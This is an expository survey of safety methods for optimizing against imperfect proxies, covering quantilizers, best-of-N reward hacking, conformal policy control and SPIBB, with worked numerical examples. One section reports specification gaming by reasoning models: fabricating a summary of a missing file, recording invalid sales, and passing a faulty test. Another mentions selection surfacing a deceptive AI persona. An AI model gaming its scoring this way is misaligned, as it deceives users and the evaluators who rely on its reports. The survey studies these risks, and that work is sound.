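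Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with 60,000 responses that a small language model wrote to one prompt. Their proxy matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5 per cent of responses, best-of-N with about 50 or more draws did noticeably worse than a softer method with a well-chosen setting. The softer method's expected true reward was 10 per cent higher.

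A second experiment used small reward models trained to predict the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. Sometimes a quarter of the training labels were reversed. Each trained model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. As N grew, true reward rose and then fell with some of these reward models, but with others it fell from the start, so the best choice was to return a response sampled without selection.

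Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as N grows, average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They apply it to any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top millionth, and is worthless otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good response 49 per cent of the time at N = 1, 90 per cent at N = 10, about 0.1 per cent at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 10 million, so average true reward rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

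Selection also reduced accuracy on standard reasoning tests. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters and let a small reward model choose among them. Accuracy peaked at some smaller N on all three tests and then fell:

| Test | Highest accuracy at any N (%) | Accuracy at N = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
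| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 |

At N = 512, the cost bound limits expected true cost to 512 times the baseline's. If a wrong answer has a cost of 1, the system can be wrong every time without violating the bound whenever the baseline's expected cost exceeds 0.002. The collapse on BIG-Bench Hard is therefore consistent with the theorem, which gives no useful protection at such a large N.

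Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the peak with a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of some better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √N · ε

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the baseline's responses. C is the *coverage*, the better policy's density ratio averaged over its own responses. If the baseline answers a question correctly 5 per cent of the time, a policy that gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, has a density ratio of 20 on each of them, so C = 20.

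The first term shrinks because more draws make it more likely that at least one is good. The second follows from the density-ratio cap. Squared error is never negative, so the cost bound applies to it, and its average under best-of-N is at most N·ε². The average error is therefore at most the square root of that, √N·ε. With ε = 0.05 and 100 draws, the second term is 0.5, which is half the range of rewards.

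The best N grows in proportion to (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about (C·ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √C · ε, and that best-of-N cannot always reach this limit. When C is small and ε is 0.001, the best-of-N shortfall is roughly 0.01 and the limit is roughly 0.001. Best-of-N comes close to the limit if the comparison policy's largest density ratio is about the same as its average, as it is when every answer is either right or wrong.

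### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to stop at the right N. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates it from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. Raising N slightly gives more weight to responses above the percentile e^(−1/N), which is about 0.905 for N = 10, and less to those below it. HedgeTune looks for the N at which the gain from the first group cancels the loss from the second. This can work well when the designers can measure true reward, but the quantilizer is meant for costs they cannot measure.

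Khalaf and colleagues also propose two softer forms of selection. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N draws at random, favoring those with higher scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its largest density ratio equals the average number of draws.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, *inference-time pessimism*, keeps the strength of selection fixed as the number of samples grows. It gives zero probability to responses that score below a cut-off and multiplies the baseline probability of the rest by (score − cut-off)/β, where a larger β means milder selection. The resulting policy is the best one under a penalty on χ² divergence, which is the mean squared deviation of the density ratio from 1 under the baseline. The algorithm uses N draws to estimate the cut-off, then accepts each draw with probability proportional to its multiplier. More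 draws bring the output closer to that policy. Extra samples don't strengthen a quantilizer's selection either, because they only locate its cut-off more precisely.

With evenly spread scores, all these methods can have a density-ratio cap of 10, and therefore the same cost bound, but they earn different average scores:

| Method | Average proxy score |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 |
| Inference-time pessimism, β = 0.02 | 0.933 |
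| Best-of-ten | 0.909 |
| Best-of-Poisson, ten draws on average | 0.901 |

Huang and colleagues compared pessimism with best-of-N at 8,192 draws per question. For one language model, Phi-3-Mini, selection changed accuracy relative to an ordinary draw by these percentages:

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
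| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented the loss seen with best-of-N. In the other experiments, the choice of reward model mattered far more than the selection method, and Huang and colleagues say that many of the differences between the methods are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, since they tuned β but kept best-of-N fixed at 8,192 draws.

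Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it penalizes every unusual response, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Their method, *caution*, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This network's prediction error tends to be large on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the score. At 512 draws, caution raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 1.7 to 11.0 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard.

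On BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the response with the smallest prediction error did better still, at 22.1 per cent. The same was true on MATH-500, so using the reward model's score made results worse on both tests. Caution also doesn't tighten the cost bound, because it still returns one of N draws and its density ratio can be as high as N. A harmful response escapes the penalty if the second network's prediction error on it is small.

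Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question how Huang and colleagues measure success. They instead judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that a judge prefers its response to one from the baseline. By that measure, best-of-N is optimal with a well-chosen N but still deteriorates when N is too large. Their remedy penalizes any probability above M times the baseline's. If M is 10 and a policy gives probability 0.05 to a response that the baseline gives 0.001, the excess is 0.04. A policy with no excess has a density-ratio cap of M, and the highest-scoring policy of that kind is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

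Sriraman and Block prove that this method's guarantee does not weaken as N grows. But win rate measures how often a response is better, not by how much. A policy could win 99 comparisons in 100 and do enormous damage in the other, the kind of cost quantilizers are supposed to limit.

### Is a language model a safe baseline?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues that quantilizing a language model adds little. A designer might prompt the model to describe how a good person would do a task, sample many answers and keep one of the best. A single sample is about as safe as a random good person, but no more capable. Such a person is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry.

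More selection makes the model more likely to portray a more capable biologist than any now living, but also more likely to portray a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Asking in the prompt for an extremely capable person has a similar effect. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

The second part of the argument concerns computing power. One *bit* of selection halves the set of acceptable outputs, so a 0.1-quantilizer provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and takes ten samples. Twenty bits would take about a million samples. Jermyn expects a larger model with more training to be a better use of the computing power.

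The experiments above suggest that this understates what selection can achieve. Choosing among 8,192 answers is 13 bits of selection, and with a good reward model it raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on MATH by more than 40 per cent. The gain depends on coverage, so selection helps a model that already solves a problem one time in fifty but does almost nothing for one that succeeds one time in a billion.

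One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer. They are an alternative to other kinds of AI system for cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter thinks the safety lost through filtering matters less than the possibility that the training distribution is already unsafe, and suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid repeated sampling. The theorem supports the point about the training distribution, because its limit is k/q, and a large k makes that limit useless even for mild selection.

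The guarantee does not require an upper limit on each action's hidden cost, contrary to another commenter's claim. The theorem requires limits only on the baseline's expected cost and on hidden benefits.

A third suggestion is to feed the model's outputs back into its training, so that its imitation of a fairly good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn grants that this might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but finds a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous system plausible. The quantilizer's bound does not rule this out, because the permitted cost multiplies with each round of selection.

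### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Whether a modern language model is a safe baseline depends partly on how often it already exploits faulty scoring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured this in eight settings. The paper counts a model as gaming its specification when it takes a high-scoring action that its developers or users did not intend.

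In one setting, a model has to complete several tasks from text files, but one file is empty. The automatic grading checks only the answer's format, so a model can pass by inventing a summary of an article that does not exist. In another, a model can meet its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Two programming settings include a test with a wrong expected answer, so a model games the specification if its program passes every test.

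Every leading model tested did this at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have replaced these, so the rankings are weak evidence about current systems.

The comparison most relevant to the choice of baseline involves four pairs of models. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first one further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its specifications more often in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 43 per cent in non-coding settings and 301 per cent in coding settings. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to exploit them.

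A higher rate of gaming in a quantilizer's baseline means a higher k. Moving from DeepSeek V3 to the reasoning model R1 raised the rate by 56 per cent. If every instance of gaming is equally costly, the bound k/q rises by the same proportion. If a baseline games its scoring in one run out of ten, the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer allows gaming in every run.

More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which the trend reversed.

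Instructions helped more. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the specific exploit, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming settings. Letting models skip an impossible task reduced the gaming rate with the empty file to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for the other models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect instructions against specific exploits to be less effective in practice, because designers of a real system would often not know which exploits to forbid.

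## Conformal policy control and limits on deviation set from data

Designers who cannot list a system's exploits in advance may still recognize the harm afterwards. With records of that harm, they can set how far the system may depart from the baseline, instead of choosing a q or a count threshold by hand. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Conformal Policy Control*.

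They call their task the safe policy improvement problem, but they state it differently from the work on SPIBB. Each action has a reward and a separate loss, a number from 0 to B that measures how badly the action violates a safety constraint. The aim is to

maximize E_π[reward] subject to E_π[loss] ≤ α

where α is the user's risk tolerance. SPIBB's condition limits the shortfall in return, whereas this one limits a recorded harm and promises nothing about the reward.

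The method starts with a baseline policy whose expected loss is at most α, recorded data that includes losses, and an optimized policy that may be unsafe. The optimized policy can come from any training method, as long as it and the baseline give positive probability to the same actions.

Suppose the hospital now follows up its patients and records kidney damage as a loss of 5 for each high dose and 0 for the others. The doctors' average loss is 0.25, and the managers will tolerate up to 0.5. A supplier has trained software on the blood-pressure score alone, and it gives the high dose 80 per cent of the time, the moderate dose 17.5 per cent and the low dose 2.5 per cent.

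### Clipping the optimized policy

The method limits the optimized policy π to β times the baseline and then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π_β(a) = min( π(a), β·b(a) ) / ψ

Here ψ is the sum of the numerators over all actions, and β is unrelated to the β in inference-time pessimism. With β = 1, the numerator for the high dose falls from 0.8 to the doctors' probability of 0.05, while those for the moderate and low doses stay at 0.175 and 0.025. The numerators add up to ψ = 0.25, and dividing each by ψ gives probabilities of 20 per cent for the high dose, 70 per cent for the moderate dose and 10 per cent for the low dose.

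The density ratio of the high dose is therefore 4, although β is 1. Clipping removes probability and rescaling puts it back, so the effective cap on the density ratio is β/ψ. This cap is at least β because ψ is at most 1.

| β | ψ | Effective cap β/ψ | Share of high doses | Average score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 5.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 6.00 | 0.56 |
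| 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 6.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 6.88 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 0.80 | 7.55 | 4.00 |

At the smallest β, the clipped policy is the baseline, and at the largest, it is the optimized policy. In between, the quantilizer's bound applies with β/ψ in place of 1/q, so any harm, including one that nobody records, can rise to at most β/ψ times its baseline level.

For a given cap, however, a quantilizer scores higher. With q = 0.25, it also has a cap of 4 and gives the high dose 20 per cent of the time. It averages 6.4 instead of 6.2 because it never gives the low dose, while clipping keeps any poor choices the optimized policy makes.

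### Estimating risk without deploying the policy

The hospital can estimate the loss of a clipped policy from the doctors' records by weighting each record by its density ratio. With β = 1, each of the 500 high-dose records counts four times, so the estimated loss is 500 × 4 × 5 / 10,000 = 1. The hospital can calculate these weights without knowing how patients will respond to a dose, because it knows exactly how often each policy would give it.

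This estimate is unbiased for a policy that the hospital fixed in advance, but it becomes biased if the hospital estimates the loss of many candidates and picks the most aggressive one that looks safe, because candidates whose loss the data understate are more likely to pass. Suppose 20 candidates all exceed the tolerance and each has a 10 per cent chance of looking safe. If the errors were independent, at least one unsafe candidate would pass 88 per cent of the time. Estimates from the same records are correlated, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Prinster and colleagues connect this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the estimate of the best-looking option to be too favourable.

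### Conformal risk control

To correct for the selection, they adapt a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). That method tunes a setting λ for which a higher value is always safer, such as the size of a set of possible diagnoses. It chooses the smallest λ at which

(sum of the n recorded losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the worst possible loss on the next case, used because the actual loss is still unknown. With B = 1 and α = 0.05, the rule allows at most four errors in 99 records.

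The proof assumes that the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Someone who knew all n + 1 losses could then choose a λ with an expected loss of at most α. Assuming the worst about the next case gives a λ at least as high. A higher λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss stays at or below α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation averages over both the records and the next case.

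Many losses do not fall steadily as a setting becomes stricter. Suppose a medical chatbot removes claims in which it has little confidence, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If it makes four claims and only the one it is most confident in is false, a filter strict enough to remove the other three raises that share from 25 to 100 per cent. In policy control, the setting changes how often each action occurs but not the loss of each action, so the average loss can rise or fall.

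The guarantee then weakens. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps: a loss that never rises with λ makes the procedure stable, and stability gives the guarantee. If the loss can rise with λ, the expected loss can exceed α by an amount of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of settings tried, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.02 for 200 settings and 10,000 records.

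### Raising β from the safe end

Conformal policy control begins at the smallest β and raises it step by step. At each step it calculates

(Σ wᵢ·lossᵢ + w_max·B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

where wᵢ is the density ratio of record i under the clipped policy and w_max is the largest density ratio that the next action could have. It stops as soon as this estimate exceeds α and uses the last β that passed. A larger β that happens to look safe further along is never considered.

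If the hospital knew the probabilities exactly, it could allow an effective cap of 2, which would double the doctors' loss to 0.5. The rule allows a cap of 1.996 with 10,000 records in the expected proportions, but only 1.69 with 100 records, because the imaginary worst case then has much more influence.

The hospital can also run the method repeatedly, adding new records after each round. The exact weights then depend on every order in which the records could have arrived, which is too much to compute, so the implementation instead treats all past records as draws from a single mixture of the earlier policies and estimates w_max from a sample. The theorem applies only to the exact weights.

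In later rounds, the method can measure the density ratio against the previous clipped policy instead of the original baseline. The caps then multiply, as they do in repeated quantilization, but unlike repeated quantilization, each round provides new measurements of the harm.

### Sampling from the clipped policy

A language model has too many possible outputs to list them all and rescale their probabilities. The system can instead draw an output from the baseline and accept it with probability π(a)/(β·b(a)), or with certainty if that number is above 1. If it rejects the output, it draws again. In the hospital example with β = 1, the system accepts every high dose, a quarter of moderate doses and a tenth of low ones.

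This takes β/ψ draws per output on average, as many as a quantilizer with the same cap. The system can also draw from the optimized policy and reject outputs that this policy produces too often. That takes 1/ψ draws, which is fewer whenever β is above 1. With β = 4, the two methods take 10 and 2.5 draws. Both require the probability of each output under both policies.

### The guarantee

The theorem states that the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

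α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how unstable the choice of β is. It is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. Prinster and colleagues need this term because searching from the safe end is not enough on its own. For the related problem of tuning a loss directly, they construct three loss functions for which such a search has an expected loss of 1.5α.

With 10,000 records, replacing a high-dose record with a moderate-dose one changes the hospital's β by about 0.2 per cent, so the extra term is at most about 0.01. With 100 records, the same replacement changes β by about 20 per cent, and the extra term could be around 0.9, well above the tolerance of 0.5. When tuning a loss directly, users who know how quickly the loss can change can compensate for the extra term by setting a stricter tolerance. Prinster and colleagues say a similar adjustment would work for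 policies.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline's expected loss is at most α, that losses lie between 0 and B, that the baseline's own estimate passes the test on the available records, and that the mix of situations stays the same. So if the hospital begins to admit older patients with weaker kidneys, it has to recalibrate.

Conformal policy control bounds the average loss across datasets, whereas SPIBB's guarantee holds with high probability. An expected loss of 0.5 could mean a loss of 0.2 on nine datasets out of ten and 3.2 on the tenth, and a hospital with only one dataset could incur the larger loss. The loss is also averaged over patients, so one group could suffer most of the harm. In return, conformal policy control can deploy a restrained version of an unsafe policy, whereas the method of Thomas and colleagues would reject that policy and look for another.

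### Experiments

In the first test of policy control, a learner had to choose which examples to add to its training data. The three datasets covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending, and had between 1,503 and 33,005 records. The learner preferred examples it was uncertain about, but these were often unusual ones that the experimenters had marked as infeasible. It started with 48 examples and chose ten more, with a tolerance of α = 0.2. Conformal policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control, perhaps because infeasible examples had noisier measurements.

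This is weak evidence for the theorem. Only about ten of the 48 initial examples were available for calibration, so one record could change β substantially. The printed settings also imply that the baseline violated the theorem's first assumption. On average, half of the examples were infeasible, and the initial sampling made the most typical example only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the least typical. At least 1/(1 + e), or 27 per cent, of the baseline's choices would therefore be infeasible, above the tolerance of 20 per cent. Either the experiment used other settings or the theorem did not apply to it.

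The second test imitated the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters generated sequences of 32 symbols, and a sequence was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of adjacent symbols. The baseline was a model trained on improvements found by a simpler search. Over 20 rounds, the experimenters trained it further to prefer higher-scoring sequences, using a method already known to produce many infeasible ones.

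Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80 per cent. Conformal policy control held that share to the chosen tolerance while scores continued to improve. With tolerances above 0.6, the controlled models did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations. Prinster and colleagues call this moderate control, but it allows more than 60 per cent of outputs to be infeasible. That is acceptable when an infeasible sequence only wastes one evaluation, and we can learn little from it about harms that people would want to keep rare.

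A third test ran a standard optimizer that learns the constraint as it goes, with and without conformal policy control, on a two-dimensional problem with α = 0.4. On its own, the optimizer exceeded 0.4 at all three settings of its randomness. With conformal policy control, it stayed well below 0.4 and found solutions about as good or better.

### Compared with a hand-chosen q

The main advantage is that the user specifies an acceptable amount of harm and the data determine the limit on deviation. A designer who sets q from k has to assume that all the harm lies among the top-scoring actions. Suppose the baseline causes harm in 1 per cent of cases and the designer will accept 2 per cent. The quantilizer's bound then requires q to be at least 0.5, a cap of 2. If the harm is unrelated to the score, 10,000 records could justify a cap of about 100. However, a policy with that cap might draw on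 only about 100 of those records, of which perhaps one would be harmful, so the choice of β would be unstable.

A hospital that has recorded kidney damage can also subtract it from the score before training a policy. The best policy would then be to give everyone the moderate dose, which is worth 6 per patient, compared with about 5.5 for the clipped policy at a cap of 2. Calibration would still be useful for checking the new policy.

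The method depends on observing the harm. In the original hospital, the records omit kidney damage, so every recorded loss is zero. Only the imaginary worst case would then limit the cap, which would be about αn/(B − α), or 1,111, far above the optimized policy's largest density ratio of 16. The method would therefore deploy the supplier's software unchanged and raise the true cost from 0.25 to 4. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would have limited that cost to 0.5 without any record of the damage.

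Imperfect records cause a milder version of the same problem. Prinster and colleagues also tested their extension of conformal risk control on filtering false claims from medical answers, and it kept the share of false claims at or below every target from 0.5 to 10 per cent. But the claims were labelled true or false by a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared them with reference answers, so the result covers only the errors that this model could detect.

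Very large losses also cause difficulty, even when people would certainly notice them. The imaginary worst case adds about B/n to the estimate, so the method can't depart from the baseline until n reaches about B/α. If one possible outcome in the hospital had a loss of a million, the method would need about two million records to depart from the baseline at a tolerance of 0.5.

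## How the guarantees compare on one problem and against a searched proxy

The hospital's records included kidney damage for some methods and left it out for others, so they do not put the guarantees on equal terms. A smaller problem does. A trusted baseline chooses among three actions:

| Action | Baseline probability | Score (proxy) | Unrecorded harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
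| B | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | 20 | −19 |

The baseline's average score is 0.523. Its expected true cost is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so its average true value is 0.323.

### One problem, two guarantees

Suppose SPIBB is given 10,000 records and a count threshold of N∧ = 50. C appears about 100 times, which is above the threshold, so SPIBB chooses it every time. The recorded return rises from 0.523 to 1, as the safe policy improvement guarantee allows, but the expected true cost rises to 20, which is 100 times the baseline's.

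With only 1,000 records, C appears about ten times, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 1 per cent and gives the other 99 per cent to B. The score is 0.703 and the expected true cost stays at 0.2, so the true value is 0.503, which is better than the baseline's.

B and C together fill the top tenth exactly, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses B 90 per cent of the time and C 10 per cent. Its expected true cost is 2, ten times the baseline's, which is the most the bound allows. Its score is 0.73, but its true value is −1.27, well below the baseline's 0.323.

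Designers who knew that k was 0.2 would have imitated the baseline instead of choosing this q. Under the rule from Taylor's game, keeping only C guarantees −19, keeping B and C guarantees −1.27, and keeping all three, which means imitating the baseline, guarantees 0.323. Setting q at 0.1 gives the best guarantee only if k is between 0.003 and 0.023.

Two changes to the problem reverse the ranking. In one, C does a harm of 1 instead of 20. In the other, the harm is still 20 but the records include it, so C's score becomes −19. The average true values are:

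| Policy | Harm of 20, unrecorded | Harm of 1, unrecorded | Harm of 20, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.323 | 0.513 | 0.323 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | −1.27 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SPIBB, 1,000 records | 0.503 | 0.693 | 0.503 |
| SPIBB, 10,000 records | −19 | 0 | 0.70 |

The quantilizer improves on the baseline for any harm below 2.3, including a harm of 1. SPIBB with 10,000 records improves on the baseline only if the harm is below about 0.48.

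When the records include the harm, SPIBB with 10,000 records does best because it drops C and always chooses B. With 1,000 records it has to keep C at 1 per cent, even though the few records of C all show terrible outcomes. The quantilizer now ranks C last and fills its top tenth with B and a little of A.

Even if harm is recorded, a dataset may contain no examples of it when it is rare. Suppose C causes a harm of 2,000 one time in 100 and no harm otherwise, so that its average harm is still 20. A dataset with 100 uses of C has a 37 per cent chance of containing no harmful case, in which case SPIBB would choose C every time. SPIBB's theorem allows for this only through Vmax, which rises to about 2,000 and makes the permitted loss far larger.

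### What more data does to each limit

In a problem with one state, SPIBB can raise an action's probability only if the action makes up at least N∧/n of the n records. Its density ratio therefore cannot exceed about n/N∧, and this limit grows with the dataset. For the original problem, with an unrecorded harm of 20:

| Records | SPIBB's limit, n/N∧ | Largest density ratio | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
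| 500 | 10 | 1 | 0.323 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 11 | 0.503 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 11 | 0.503 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | −19 |

At 500 records, even B falls short of the threshold, so SPIBB copies the baseline. Near 5,000 records, C appears about 50 times, and whether SPIBB leaves it at 1 per cent or always chooses it depends on chance.

The quantilizer's density-ratio cap is 10 regardless of the number of records. In SPIBB, each additional record of C brings C closer to the threshold, even though it provides evidence about C's score but not about the harm that the records omit. Conformal policy control has the same weakness because the cap it allows also grows with the number of records that show no harm.

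Designers could hold SPIBB's limit at 10 by setting N∧ to a tenth of the number of records. With 10,000 records, the threshold would be 1,000. B would appear only 900 times, so SPIBB would copy the baseline. This would be safe but gain nothing, because SPIBB cannot raise a rare action's probability by a limited amount.

### What each guarantee assumes and what it costs

| | Quantilizer | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
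| Baseline's hidden harm | Expected true cost at most k | No limit assumed |
| Knowledge of the baseline | Samples from it are enough | Its probabilities, or an estimate from the records |
| Data | No minimum for the bound | At least N∧ records of every action it changes |
| Proxy | May omit harms but not benefits | Must be the true reward |
| Highest possible score | Average of the baseline's top fraction q | Best policy among well-documented actions |
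| Score lost in the example | 0.27 | 0.297 with 1,000 records, none with 10,000 |

The last row shows how far each method's score falls short of 1, the score for always choosing C. The shortfall would be a real loss if C were harmless.

The word "trusted" therefore covers two different assumptions. A quantilizer needs a baseline that rarely does harm, even if it performs poorly. SPIBB needs a baseline that people have observed often enough. That baseline may be harmful or incompetent, because the guarantee is only that the new policy will not be much worse. A hospital could have good grounds for only one of these assumptions. For example, a newly arrived team of excellent doctors has few records, while a badly run clinic may have millions.

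Neither method takes an action that the baseline never takes. If a fourth action, D, had a true value of 5 but no doctor had ever tried it, neither method would choose it.

Both guarantees also assume that an action's effects depend only on the action and the recorded state. Suppose the baseline takes C only on the one occasion in 100 when some unrecorded circumstance makes it harmless. The baseline's expected true cost is then zero, and so is the quantilizer's bound calculated from it. But a quantilizer that cannot observe the circumstance takes C on a tenth of all occasions, and its expected true cost is about 2. SPIBB with 10,000 records takes C every time, even if the records track harm, because they show none from C.

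### Is quantilizing too expensive?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider agents that optimize "less strongly", on the theory that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the behaviour the designers want. They expect quantilizers to reduce performance significantly, because the method restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and they do not expect the added safety to justify that loss.

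The restriction is uniform, since the quantilizer in the example applies the same tenfold cap to B, which is harmless, as to C. But Shah and colleagues do not measure the cost, and they say that most of the methods in this part of their paper have not been tested in frontier systems.

How much gain a cap gives up also depends on the task. Over 100 separate choices, a tenfold cap on the whole sequence leaves very little of the possible gain. For a single answer from a language model, selection can raise accuracy a lot, as it did for Phi-3-Mini on MATH, but that took 8,192 draws and therefore a very loose cap. The judgement is most convincing for autonomous agents that make long series of decisions, and a tight cap would also matter most for these systems.

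Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about *minimax regret*, in which an agent prepares for the possible world where it could improve most. They think researchers may be able to reduce its drawbacks and keep the safety benefit. Petrik and colleagues use a related robust method, but they measure the shortfall against a baseline instead of the best possible policy. The only method Shah and colleagues describe as tested in frontier systems is short-sighted training, which rewards each step according to an overseer's approval and ignores later outcomes.

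How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Sampling from a language model solves this for single outputs, but not for an agent that acts over weeks. Everitt and colleagues also leave open when an agent could set its own threshold as it gains experience, instead of relying on designers to choose one.

### When q is too large, too small or beside the point

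With a harm of 1, the A-B-C problem shows that a poor choice of q can lose the benefit of quantilizing. At q = 0.5 the quantilizer chooses A 80 per cent of the time, and its true value of 0.526 is barely above the baseline's 0.513. At q = 0.01 it always chooses C, and its true value is 0. The useful settings lie between these, and q = 0.1 gives a true value of 0.63. With a harm of 20, every q below 1 does worse than imitation. The proxy is then at fault, because it gives the highest score to the action that does nearly all the damage, and a quantilizer always keeps the highest-scoring action.

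The system could instead accept any action whose score is close to the maximum, rather than a fixed fraction of the baseline. This avoids filling the selection with mediocre actions, but it removes the cap on the density ratio. If the system accepts scores within 10 per cent of the maximum, only C qualifies, and its density ratio is 100.

A more promising idea is to give the system a modest goal that safe plans can achieve. Designers might ask for one paperclip, give no credit for a second, and provide wire and tools. People know how to make a paperclip with these, so the designers can be fairly sure that a safe plan exists, and there are probably many similar ones.

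The A-B-C problem shows why capping the proxy helps. Capping it at 0.7 makes B and C tie for the best score. If the system picks among tied actions in the baseline's proportions, it then chooses B 90 per cent of the time and C 10 per cent, as the 0.1-quantilizer does. Capping the proxy at a level that a tenth of the baseline's actions reach has the same effect as setting q at 0.1. This works only if the system breaks ties in the baseline's proportions, because a maximizer that broke them another way could choose C every time.

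### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Some critics see nothing new in quantilizers. They argue that a perfect optimizer that must describe its chosen strategy in n bits scores about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n, give or take a few bits.

If the baseline favours strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has a baseline probability of roughly 2^−n or more, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2^−n keeps only strategies that score at least as well. Conversely, suppose a computer program lists strategies drawn at random from the baseline. About one in 2^n belongs to the top fraction 2^−n, so the position of the first such strategy takes about n bits to write down. The optimizer can output that position with a short instruction to run the program. Safety researchers had already considered limiting an AI system's inputs and outputs and found it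 unsatisfactory, so the critics reject quantilizers too.

This argument is about scores and leaves out harm. An optimizer with a two-bit output can distinguish A, B and C, and it would choose C every time, at an expected true cost of 20. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 chooses C 4 per cent of the time, at an expected true cost of 0.8.

The safety of a short output depends on what it can select. If a four-bit output can only pick one of 16 fresh draws from the baseline, the optimizer is doing best-of-16 sampling. It chooses C about 15 per cent of the time, and its expected true cost is at most 16 times the baseline's. If the four bits can select any of 16 computer programs, no such limit applies. The critics are right about capability, however, because a quantilizer with a tight cap can use only a few bits to improve on its baseline.

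### An adversary that chooses the costs

So far the harm has been on C. Now suppose an adversary chooses where to put it, as in Taylor's game, while keeping the baseline's expected true cost at 0.2.

Against the 0.1-quantilizer, the adversary can put a harm of 20 on C or about 2.2 on B. Either choice raises the expected true cost to 2, which is the most it can reach because the cost bound holds for every cost function. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore holds against this adversary, but it does not ensure a good result, as the true value of −1.27 shows.

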